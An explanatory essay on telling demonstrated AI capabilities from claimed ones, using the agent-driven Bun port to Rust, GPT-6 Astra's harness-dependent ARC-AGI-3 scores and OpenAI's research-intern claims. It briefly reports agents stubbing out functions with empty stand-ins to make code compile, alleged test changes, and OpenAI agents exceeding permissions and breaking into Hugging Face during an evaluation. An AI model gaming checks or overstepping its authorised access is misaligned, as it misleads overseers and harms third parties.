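# How to Judge Whether an AI Capability Exists in Practice or Only in Principle

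## The different things meant by "an AI can do this"

A capability claim is a statement that a named AI system can do a named task under stated conditions. "Can" may mean that logic and physics don't rule the task out, that a system has done it once, that the system succeeds at a known rate, that people depend on the system for the task, or that a later system will be able to do it. Each meaning requires different evidence, and two people who disagree about whether AI "can" do something are often arguing about different claims.

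Researchers also disagree about what "capability" means. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026), a paper on testing AI in the places where people use it, defines a model's capabilities as the things it can "reliably perform" given specified inputs and conditions, which excludes a lucky success. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) look for the best an AI agent can do with enough resources and some human help past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. The same run could therefore demonstrate a capability for Kapoor and colleagues but not under the definition in *Real-World AI Evaluation*.

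A case from 2026 shows why the difference matters. Bun is a widely used toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, and its founder, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes how AI agents translated its 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many memory errors. The job took 11 days in May. About 50 automated workflows wrote, reviewed and repaired the code while Sumner supervised. He put the cost at around $165,000 and guessed that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic, which makes the AI model he used, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him, as he discloses at the top of the post.

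### Words for the system and for the evidence

A *model* is the trained network, which turns an input (usually text) into an output. Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. A *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Sumner's harness was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, running workflows that handed out files, assigned reviewers to the results and sent errors back for repair. The *system* is the model and the harness together. Sumner writes that he would have had to build his own harness without Claude Code's workflow feature, so the achievement belongs to the system and not to the model alone.

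*Elicitation* is the effort that people put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, budget or further training. Sumner did a lot of it. He spent three hours working out translation rules with the model, tried them on 3 of the 1,448 files, assigned at least two AI reviewers to find faults in each AI author's work, and ran about 64 agents at once at the peak. Someone who just typed "rewrite this in Rust" into the same model would have tested what it can do with almost no elicitation. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so people can compare systems on the same work.

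The remaining terms concern evidence. An *existence proof* is one verified success, which shows that a system did the task at least once but not how often it would. The *burden of proof* is the duty to supply the evidence, and whoever bears it loses the argument if they supply none. An *evidence threshold* is how probable a claim must be before someone may assert it or act on it. A bank using AI to port its payment code needs a higher threshold than a hobbyist trying an AI port on a spare copy of a project.

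### Five grades of claim

| Grade | What makes it true | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible in principle | Logic, physics and theory leave room for it, though no system has yet done it | A proof of impossibility; the failures of today's systems do not count |
| Shown once | One verified success by a named system | Evidence that the result is wrong, or that a person or a shortcut did the decisive work |
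| Repeatable under test | The system succeeds at a stated rate over a defined set of attempts, with the failures counted | A fresh set of attempts with a clearly lower rate |
| Relied on in real use | People use the system for the task and bear the cost when it fails | Users drop it, redo its work, or turn out to use it for something else |
| Projected for a future system | The system arrives by the stated date and does the task | The date passes without it; until then, critics can attack only the reasoning |

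A claim that something is possible in principle is easy to make and hard to refute, but it can be false. Computer scientists have proved that no program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave alike. So an AI cannot, even in principle, certify any port as faithful, and anyone who ports software has to rely on tests or on proofs for particular cases. No such result rules out porting itself, which people have long done by hand. Until May 2026, "an AI can port Bun" was only a claim about what is possible in principle. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, admits that he had not thought the technology was there. His doubt was about the systems of the day, so it could be answered by a demonstration but not by an argument that such a port was possible in principle.

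The phrase *demonstrated in practice* has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. It means that an existing system does the task at a stated success rate and cost, under conditions that resemble real use. A single success doesn't meet this standard, and neither does a high success rate on a test that looks nothing like the work.

### What the Bun port supports

The port best fits "shown once", provided the claim is worded carefully. A defensible version is roughly that a pre-release Claude Fable 5, run through Claude Code and supervised by the engineer who founded the project, ported half a million lines of code that came with a large test suite. Sumner reports that the whole suite, which has over 60,000 tests on Linux alone, passed on every platform before he merged the new code, and that no tests were skipped or deleted.

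Kelley's sharpest objection is that this suite had let through a steady stream of bugs in the Zig version, so it shouldn't be trusted to vet a million lines of what he calls unreviewed code. "Unreviewed" is contestable, since AI reviewers went over every line and Sumner read much of the code himself, but Kelley has a point about the suite. Sumner reports 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. In one of them, an instruction that ran in every Zig build was silently dropped from the Rust release builds, which broke live reloading for some web projects while the developers' debug builds kept working. The team fixed all 19. These regressions hardly make the port a failure, but they do show that it didn't preserve Bun's behaviour exactly. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* also reported in May that critics say changes to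 some tests helped the Rust version pass. The statement that no tests were "skipped or deleted" doesn't answer this charge, since a test can be changed without being removed, but comparing the suite before and after the port would.

Sumner also supervised the work. He decided to translate everything at once instead of piece by piece, read the agents' output for most of the 11 days, and rewrote the workflows when they went wrong. At one stage the agents got code to compile by replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, and he had to change the instructions to stop it. He doesn't report how often he intervened. Kapoor and colleagues warn that headline results can overstate an agent's autonomy when nobody documents the human help, as the claim "an AI ported Bun by itself" would. It is more defensible to say that Sumner ported Bun using agents. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for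 a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, make the same distinction between what a model is able to do and what a user is able to do with it.

Sumner is also an interested party. Kelley remarks that a trillion-dollar company has a lot of money at stake in the post. Kelley has an interest too, since his language just lost its most prominent user after a long falling-out. Because both have interests, the parts that outsiders can check deserve most of the weight. The code change was public on GitHub. The $165,000 figure rests on Sumner's word, and the year of work for three engineers is an estimate of something nobody tried.

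The port does not show that the capability is "repeatable under test", because one attempt yields no success rate. Its 1,448 files were not separate attempts at porting a codebase, since they shared one rulebook, one test suite and one supervisor. *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's developers migrated ten code packages in a month, and that one of them, Mike Krieger, turned a Python codebase into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. Ten successes are better evidence than one, but the company does not say how many migrations its developers started, so the success rate could be 100 percent (ten of ten) or, for example, 25 percent (ten of forty). Krieger ran his whole migration three times and threw away the first two results, so his own rate is one in one or one in three, depending on what counts as an attempt.

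MirrorCode, a benchmark introduced in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), measures a related ability. The research group Epoch AI developed it with METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Models have to rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing the source code or getting human help. For its leaderboard, Epoch AI uses 15 of the programs in two programming languages each, runs each of the 30 tasks three times, and scores the results partly on tests that the model never sees. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56 percent and that every model failed on the most complex tasks.

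The Bun port has no figure of that kind, and it would be a mistake to apply this one to it. Sumner's agents had the source code and an expert's help, but Bun is far bigger than, for example, the 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit that Opus 4.7 rebuilt in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI also cautions that the models have probably seen many of the original programs in training, which may inflate the scores.

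The port also looks strong in the sense of "relied on in real use." Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June. A month later, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code and concluded that the port was running on millions of devices. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred Sumner and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable release on 20 August, and Sumner's release notes for *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) show that the team was still building on it in October.

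All these users, though, rely on the translated program, not on an AI's ability to translate programs. Use on this scale is good evidence that the result works, so it strengthens the case for "shown once". Companies routinely handing their migrations to such a system would be evidence that people rely on the ability itself, but so far the ten packages inside Anthropic are almost the only example.

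As for projection, the port used an existing model and does not directly support any forecast, but people drew forecasts from it anyway. On the day of the merge, Willison (2026) quoted the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto as saying that Bun could now be in "probably any language they want in roughly a week or two". That extrapolates a long way from one port between one pair of languages. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, asked how repeatable the process was and listed what it needs: a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will work. Many old codebases have none of these. Pessimistic forecasts did no better. Sumner did not expect the experiment to succeed at first, and according to Techzine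 he was still suggesting on 5 May that the new code might never become part of Bun, nine days before he merged it.

### How the grades come apart

A common error is to infer a broad ability from a narrow result. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, describes companies that test a model on multiple-choice science questions and then claim it is capable of "reasoning". The error is even easier to make with a single success. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, makes it a rule that a demonstration does not establish how reliably a system succeeds. A system that succeeds on one attempt in twenty has about a 64 percent chance of at least one success in twenty independent tries (1 − 0.95²⁰), and people post the successful run.

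The opposite error, concluding from a failed run that an AI can't do something, gets less attention. Two minutes into Sumner's first full run, agents sharing one copy of the code began issuing commands that shelved or erased each other's work. Anyone who had stopped there could have reported in good faith that AI agents cannot port a codebase of this size. Sumner banned the commands, and the port went ahead. Kapoor and colleagues list more ordinary obstacles that can stop an agent from finishing a task it could otherwise do, such as a CAPTCHA, a limit on requests, or a badly built button. In their own trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store, but a person had to step in once, when the agent lost track of where it had stored some credentials. Under a strict no-help rule, that run might well have scored zero. A failure should first raise doubts about the setup,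 and it starts to count as evidence against the model once someone has made a serious effort at elicitation and the model still fails.

A claim can hold at one grade in the table and fail at the one before it, so the grades don't form a ladder like the technology readiness levels that engineers use to rate how mature an invention is. An ability can exist before anyone can buy it. The model version that ported Bun was not on sale when it did the work, and Orosz notes that Fable was later unavailable for a time under US export controls, which did not undo the port. Companies can also sell a product that lacks the ability. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) points out that a system can come with persuasive documentation for a property that nobody has established. A migration service could keep its customers happy for years while its engineers quietly repaired the model's mistakes.

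## State the claim so that evidence can settle it

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, has two official scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent, and both are correct. The benchmark is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the scores come from two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

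Someone who says that Astra solves practically all of ARC-AGI-3 and someone who says that it scores less than two-thirds can both be right, because neither has specified the harness. Their claims don't conflict, so further testing wouldn't settle the argument.

### A form for capability claims

Anyone who wants to test or repeat a claim should first fill in nine fields. The last column gives the entries for Astra's lower score.

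| Field | What to write down | Astra's 62.7 percent |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model version and settings, harness, tools | GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort, Standard harness, no added tools |
| Range of tasks | The kind of task and where the examples came from | Turn-based games from a set that ARC Prize keeps out of public view |
| Criterion of success | What counts as done | Completing levels, and doing so in few actions |
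| Rate | Successes out of all attempts, or the score | A score of 62.7 percent |
| Attempts | How many tries, and which of them count | One run |
| Time and money | What the result cost | $26,098 at retail prices |
| Human help | Instructions, hints, corrections, rescues | No instructions about rules or goals |
| Comparison group | Which people or systems did the same tasks | About 500 members of the public |
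| Date | When the result appeared | 3 September 2026 |

Filling in the form for the higher score reveals a second difference, in reasoning effort, which is a setting for how much work the model puts into a problem. The 62.7 percent came from maximum effort and the 99.9 percent from a lower setting called "high". With the two harnesses, the model scored 62.7 and 98.6 percent at maximum effort, and 54.8 and 99.9 percent at high effort. Changing the harness therefore raised the score by about 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. The widely quoted comparison between 62.7 and 99.9 percent mixes the effects of the harness and the effort setting.

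Leaving the comparison field blank did more damage. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 percent. The Next Web points this out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, but that baseline is the median among players who completed the level, so it excludes people who gave up.

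The fields for attempts and money can also be surprising. ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run without averaging. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5 percent at low effort and 35.2 percent with reasoning set to "none". A higher score at the "none" setting is unexpected, and one run per setting can't show whether the difference is real or luck. The same policy caps a run at $10,000, yet each of the twelve Astra runs in the published results cost more than $17,000.

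The date of a claim matters because published figures can change within a single day. The journalist Emily Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found five altered figures, according to The Next Web. Astra's rate of made-up answers went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. Sol's score on a hacking test doubled to 11.5 percent. The new score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell, so the system field had changed along with the number.

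### When a success counts as an ability

A complete form still leaves open what "able" means. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin address this by starting with an obviously inadequate test and repairing it one fault at a time. In their *naive protocol*, an evaluator writes one question, fixes the conditions (the prompt, for example) and runs the model once. The evaluator then concludes that the model has the ability if it answered correctly and lacks it otherwise.

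A model could pass this protocol by luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token (a word or a piece of one) at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM could give any answer that a real model gives. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular ten-token answer is 1 in 10⁵⁰, but if it did, it would count as having the ability under the naive protocol. Harding and Sharadin therefore add a *reliability* condition, which requires the model to succeed across a range of suitable questions. The more reliably it succeeds, the stronger the evidence. They don't set a required success rate, and they note that a single success may be worrying enough for a harmful ability such as producing hate speech.

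Failures can also be misleading. Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but does badly when he is distracted or the light is poor. His *competence*, what he is able to do, stays the same while his *performance* drops. Models are also very sensitive to conditions, and a new prompt can turn failure into success. To account for this, what Harding and Sharadin call the *orthodox analysis* counts a model as able to do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions. They suggest that most machine learning practitioners work with this idea. By that standard, Astra is able to solve the ARC-AGI-3 games, because reliable success with one suitable harness is enough.

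Harding and Sharadin think the orthodox analysis is still too loose, since a model can succeed reliably by coincidence. Kevin might sort the vases by how worn they look, when the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. They also cite BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from another, largely by using crude rules such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples in which those rules gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell. So Harding and Sharadin add a *non-coincidence* condition, under which a success doesn't count if the model reached it by doing something other than the task.

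Their own proposal meets all three conditions with one extra clause. It says a model is able to do a task if, under some set of conditions, the model reliably succeeds *when it "tries"*. They put "tries" in quotation marks because they aren't claiming that models have intentions. A model "tries" to add when adding explains its output better than any other explanation, such as repeating a number from the prompt.

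They turn this into a two-part test. The output should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?". Replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. A model told to answer 57 to every question fails the first part. A model told to give a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, even when it happens to say 57.

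The full protocol is then to ask the model many questions under several sets of conditions, check every output with a test chosen in advance, discard the outputs that weren't attempts, and see whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions.

### Testing the "trying" proposal

Suppose a model gets 1,000 addition questions, changes the subject on 400 of them, and answers 570 of the other 600 correctly. Its success rate is 57 percent overall and 95 percent on the questions it attempts. The 95 percent rate is the better answer to whether the model can add, but a shop that wants to use the model to total customers' purchases should care about the 57 percent rate.

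If the model attempts only 20 questions and gets 19 right, the rate is still 95 percent, but it's hard to conclude much from it. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model "tries" on only a narrow range of questions. Anyone who reports a success rate among attempts should therefore also report how many outputs they threw out.

The test can also throw out real failures, which is a more awkward problem. Suppose a model answers 60 to both 23 + 34 and 24 + 34. Under the test, it wasn't "trying" to add, because its answer stayed the same when the numbers changed, so the evaluator excludes both wrong answers. Many consistent mistakes can be redescribed as success at some other task, as these could be called estimates, and a generous evaluator could exclude most of a model's errors this way. Choosing the test in advance limits this freedom but doesn't remove it.

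Harding and Sharadin concede other limits. For some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input may change the right answer, so the second half of the test cannot be applied. Telling apart two abilities that always produce the same outputs may require examining the model's internal workings. They also discuss a model trained so well that it never tries to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. "If it tried, it would succeed" might still be true of that model, but it seems more natural to say that the ability is gone. As a possible repair, they suggest requiring some action that the model has a real chance of taking and that would lead to the result.

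Cost is another obstacle. Checking an addition takes two more questions, but nobody is going to pay for two more Bun ports, at Sumner's $165,000 each, to see how the agents react to a small change in the source code. For long projects, much of the evidence has to come from logs of what the system did.

The proposal is still useful because it separates claims about a model from claims about the product built on it, which people constantly confuse. Harding and Sharadin describe a model behind a perfect content filter that blocks every harmful output. The model can still produce such outputs, but the product can't. A safety researcher who tests the bare model and a spokesperson who describes the product may seem to disagree when they have only entered different systems in the system field.

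### Whether the test fits the claim

The "trying" test shows whether a model is doing the task in front of it. The guide from Stanford HAI covers the separate question of whether that task is the one the claim is about. It summarises *Measurement to Meaning*, a 2025 paper by Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues, who argue that a test's validity depends on the claim someone draws from it.

The first step in the guide is to decide whether the claim concerns a *criterion*, which people can measure directly, or a *construct*, which they can't. Accuracy at arithmetic is a criterion, and intelligence is a construct. Good results on a standard maths test are strong evidence that a model can serve as a calculator. Good results on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, are much weaker evidence that a model is intelligent, or even that it reasons like an expert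 mathematician. According to the guide, expert reasoning also takes common sense, adaptability and an awareness of one's own thinking, which the contest problems don't cover.

The guide lists five kinds of validity, and the Olympiad claim runs into trouble with each of them:

- *Content validity* is about coverage. Olympiad problems come ready-made, whereas a working mathematician also has to find a problem worth solving.
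- *Criterion validity* is about agreement with an accepted standard. Someone would have to show that models with high Olympiad scores also do well by another measure, such as expert referees' verdicts on longer proofs.
- *Construct validity* is about whether the score reflects the ability and not something else, such as memory of similar problems.
- *External validity* is about other settings. A contest problem has a known solution of manageable length, and a research problem may have none.
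- *Consequential validity* is about what happens when people act on the score, including whether it puts some groups at a disadvantage.

The guide's main worked case is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with doctorates answer correctly 65 percent of the time. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To support the broader claim that it can answer specialist questions across the sciences, the test would need to cover more fields and include open-ended questions. A high score gives little support to the claim that the model has general reasoning ability. The guide calls these ratings subjective, and another reader might rate the second claim slightly higher, but the ranking of the three claims is hard to dispute.

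Many benchmarks make this matching difficult. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Only 16 percent of the studies used statistical methods to compare models, and around half tried to measure abstract qualities such as reasoning without defining them clearly. A reader of such a study may not be able to tell whether a two-point lead is noise, or which ability it reflects.

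### Does Astra's score show AGI?

People define artificial general intelligence (AGI) in very different ways. When Astra was released, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that "we're now moving into the AGI era", as Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports. Brockman's reply fails at the first field of the form because it doesn't specify whether the era began with Astra, its predecessor or its successor. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him saying, a little more specifically, that people looking back in a couple of years might date AGI to "about this model", but nobody can check that until then.

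Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* found no formal claim of AGI in OpenAI's launch materials. The Next Web went further than those materials when it wrote that OpenAI had declared the AGI era because of the 99.9 percent figure.

ARC Prize, which had the most to gain from saying that its test had detected AGI, declined to do so. It calls Astra a step change and a major milestone, but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are closed, follow fixed rules and have a definite goal, while the real world is open-ended. ARC Prize had said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after the result. On the day of the release, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, similarly called the result impressive and said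 the key question was how robust the ability is (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

How far the score falls short of AGI depends on how AGI is defined. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Learning an unfamiliar game in few moves is a fair but small sample of that ability. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and puzzle games are very weak evidence of that. Office tests are closer to such work, and Astra's results on them were more modest. Business Standard reports 59.3 percent on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4 percent on one that tests the automation of multi-step workflows.

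The two harnesses also reflect a disagreement about how to compare models fairly. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness so that every model plays under the same conditions, and it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. Astra didn't, so by ARC Prize's reckoning it hasn't yet met a necessary condition for AGI. Harding and Sharadin would object to this method. They argue that the same conditions can hold back some models more than others, and that a fair comparison gives each model the conditions that suit it best, as long as those conditions don't give away the answer.

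Harding and Sharadin seem to have the stronger argument about what Astra can do. The Provider Adapter contains no hints about the games. It lets the model keep its earlier reasoning, much as human players remember what they have just tried. Astra scored at least 96.7 percent with it at all six effort settings, so the 99.9 percent wasn't a lucky run. The Standard harness is the safer guide to how much better Astra is than Sol until somebody publishes a score for Sol with its own adapter, which could change the comparison considerably. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with it and 30.16 percent without it. This is a vendor's figure for its own product, but if it holds up, Astra's lead over other models is smaller than its near-perfect score suggested.

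### OpenAI's "automated research intern"

Unlike claims about AGI, OpenAI's claim to have built a research intern came with a definition, but that definition is easy to satisfy. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by the following September, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal. It defines a research intern as a system that does clearly specified research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

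The definition gives a loose range of tasks and no success rate. It also requires that the system work "under human direction", but this allows any amount of human help. A system that needed correcting every hour and finished one such task in ten could arguably qualify. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes people setting priorities and assessing results, with agents rarely doing high-level planning.

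Help Net Security also reports that over half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, since human interns also need supervision, but it refutes the stronger claim many readers will have heard, that the system usually does a day's research by itself.

The wording of that statistic matters because it counts only successes. Suppose agents take on 100 tasks, succeed at 60, and need help with 33 of those. They finish 27 alone, which is 45 percent of the successes but only 27 percent of the tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's later estimates of the share of all tasks that agents completed without intervention. That share rose quickly, from 13 percent in March to 35 percent in October for tasks of four to eight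 hours, and from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours. The 35 percent can't be compared directly with "over half needed help", because the first is a share of all tasks and the second is a share of successes.

The averages also combine very different success rates. Agents completed 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing software to run finished models. "Research tasks" is too broad a category for a single rate. Eight hours is also only one working day, so none of these figures is evidence about the tasks in the definition that take a few days.

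Another figure from the same announcement spread more widely. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Effort is an input, and an agent can spend a whole day on something that a person then discards.

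### Wording for evaluators and journalists

Most of these confusions arise when a writer uses a stronger verb than the evidence supports. Each of the four common verbs commits the writer to a different claim.

| Verb | What the writer has to be able to show | A sentence that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| did | One verified event, with the system and the help it had | Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in one run with the Provider Adapter. |
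| can | Reliable success under conditions that the writer names | Astra can solve nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games if the harness preserves its reasoning between moves. |
| does | A rate in ordinary work, with the failures counted | In October, OpenAI's agents finished about 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help, by OpenAI's estimate. |
| could | Either that nothing known rules it out, or a forecast with a date and a name attached | OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. |

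"Could" is the most ambiguous of the four, because readers can't tell whether the writer means that something is possible in principle or that it is expected to happen. It's usually better to name whoever is making the forecast instead. "Can" is safe when the conditions follow in the same sentence, but headlines tend to leave them out, so "did" is the better choice there.

A report on an evaluation should disclose all nine fields and the number of test items. An evaluation card, a short standard summary that accompanies a score, is a convenient place for the fields. The Next Web reports that Anka Reuel, who co-wrote the Stanford guide, and her colleague Mike Hardy looked up one of OpenAI's in-house benchmarks in the technical document for Astra and found that the number of items was missing. Vincent Sunn Chen of the company Snorkel AI suggests that companies should also say what changed when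 they revise a published score. He doesn't regard the revisions to Astra's figures as gaming, since settings and grading often shift until the last hours before a launch, but the norm would help readers even if he is wrong.

The most useful disclosure is item-level data, meaning the result on each question or task. With it, an outsider can recompute the score, leave out faulty questions, and see whether a model fails at random or always on the same kind of problem. ARC Prize publishes the outputs, costs and scores for individual public tasks in its two older benchmarks, and replays of the games in ARC-AGI-3. It keeps other tasks secret because publishing them would spoil the test. An evaluator with secret tasks can still release the results under item numbers, without the questions.

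A claim may need a lot of rewriting before evidence can settle it. In its launch post for Astra, for example, OpenAI tells customers that "you can delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". One piece of evidence in the post is a new test, which OpenAI built after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model exceeds its permissions. Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products, and Astra did so 0 percent of the time.

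A version that matches this evidence would be: "In N trials of a test that OpenAI designed, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised scope when it faced a difficult or impossible task, while GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, did so in 48 percent of trials." This version omits "judgment" because the test covers only one kind of misjudgment, and "delegate" because no customer delegated anything. Whoever publishes it has to replace N with the number of trials, since no violations in 10 trials is much weaker evidence than none in 10,000, and state whether Astra also ran without safeguards. If Astra had them and Sol didn't, the comparison has the same fault as the one between 99.9 and 7.8.

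## Decide who must prove the claim and how much evidence is enough

Suppose testers at an AI company get an encouraging but inconclusive result on whether a new model can find unknown security flaws by itself. The safety team must decide whether to restrict the model, and the sales team must decide whether to advertise the ability to firms that might dismiss their human testers because of it. Given the same test report, the safety team can be right to act as if the ability exists while the sales team would be wrong to claim it, because their possible mistakes have different consequences.

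### How costs set the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the capability is real. Wrongly assuming that it exists costs C1, and wrongly denying it costs C2. Someone who assumes it pays C1 only if it is absent, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. Someone who denies it pays C2 only if it is real, so the expected cost is p × C2. Assuming the capability is the cheaper choice when p × C2 is greater than (1 − p) × C1, which rearranges to:

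p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

The right-hand side is the evidence threshold. If both mistakes cost the same, it is 50 percent.

Now suppose one in twenty comparable models has the ability, so the probability before the test (the *prior*) is 5 percent. The test gives a result that 80 percent of models with the ability would produce, but only 10 percent of models without it, so the result is eight times as likely if the model has the ability. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 have the ability, and 40 of those produce the result. The other 950 lack it, but 95 of them also produce the result. So 40 of the 135 models with this result, or about 30 percent, have the ability.

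| | Safety team | Sales team |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of wrongly assuming the ability (C1) | 1 (needless safeguards) | 9 (customers rely on an ability that isn't there) |
| Cost of wrongly denying it (C2) | 9 (a missed danger) | 1 (some lost sales) |
| Threshold | 10 percent | 90 percent |
| Probability after the test | 30 percent | 30 percent |
| Verdict | Act as if it exists | Don't claim it |

Starting from the same prior, the safety team would need a result that is only about twice as likely when the AI has the ability as when it doesn't, while the sales team would need one 171 times as likely.

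People rarely know exactly how much worse a missed danger would be than needless safeguards, but a rough ratio is often enough. At a probability of 30 percent, the safety team should act whenever a missed danger would be more than about 2.4 times as bad, so it should act whether the true ratio is nine or ninety. The prior can matter more. If it is 1 percent, the same test result gives a probability of only 7.5 percent, and the safety team should not act at a ratio of nine.

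C2 is easy to overstate. It is the damage from an attack multiplied by the chance that a capable, unprotected model leads to one. If an attack would cause $200 billion in damage and the chance is 1 percent, C2 is $2 billion. If safeguards cost $100 million, the threshold is just under 5 percent.

The formula also covers only two options, but a team can often keep testing. If the safety team acts at 30 percent, it has a 70 percent chance of wasting the $100 million, so a further test that settled the matter would be worth up to $70 million. It makes sense to put the safeguards in place and keep testing while they are there.

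A very large C2 pushes the threshold so low that almost any frightening story passes it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) supports precaution against irreversible harm, but warns that a society would exhaust its resources if it tried to guard against every imaginable risk. One remedy is to screen the risks first. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a risk qualifies for the closest tracking only if OpenAI can identify a causal route to severe harm and measure abilities that correspond to it. The harm must also be one that people couldn't already cause with older tools.

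### Reversing the burden of proof

The burden of proof depends on whether the prior probability that the model has the ability is above or below the threshold for adding safeguards. If the threshold is 10 percent and the prior is 5 percent, an untested model gets no extra safeguards, and anyone who wants them must produce evidence of danger. If the prior is 15 percent, the model gets the safeguards, and the developer must produce evidence that the ability is missing before removing them. In practice, a company or regulator usually sets the default by rule without writing down a prior.

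Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in May 2025, put the burden of proof on the developer. The policy set *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability that call for stronger protection, not levels of evidence. Anthropic explained that it had to apply the stronger protections if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it.

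Claude Opus 4 was one such case. Anthropic had determined that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which aim to prevent theft of the model and its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had not determined this for Opus 4, so it released the model with ASL-3 protections and kept testing it, saying it might remove the protections later. The protections involved more than 100 security controls and some extra computing, and they occasionally blocked harmless questions.

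"Sufficiently far below" doesn't specify a number, so outsiders couldn't tell how much evidence would have been enough to lift the protections. The threshold for the next level, ASL-4, was even less clear. Anthropic said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4, but *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objected that the company had not publicly defined that level, despite promising in 2023 to do so by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work. That more or less answers the charge of a broken promise, but readers still can't check whether Opus 4 needed ASL-4 without knowing how ASL-4 is defined.

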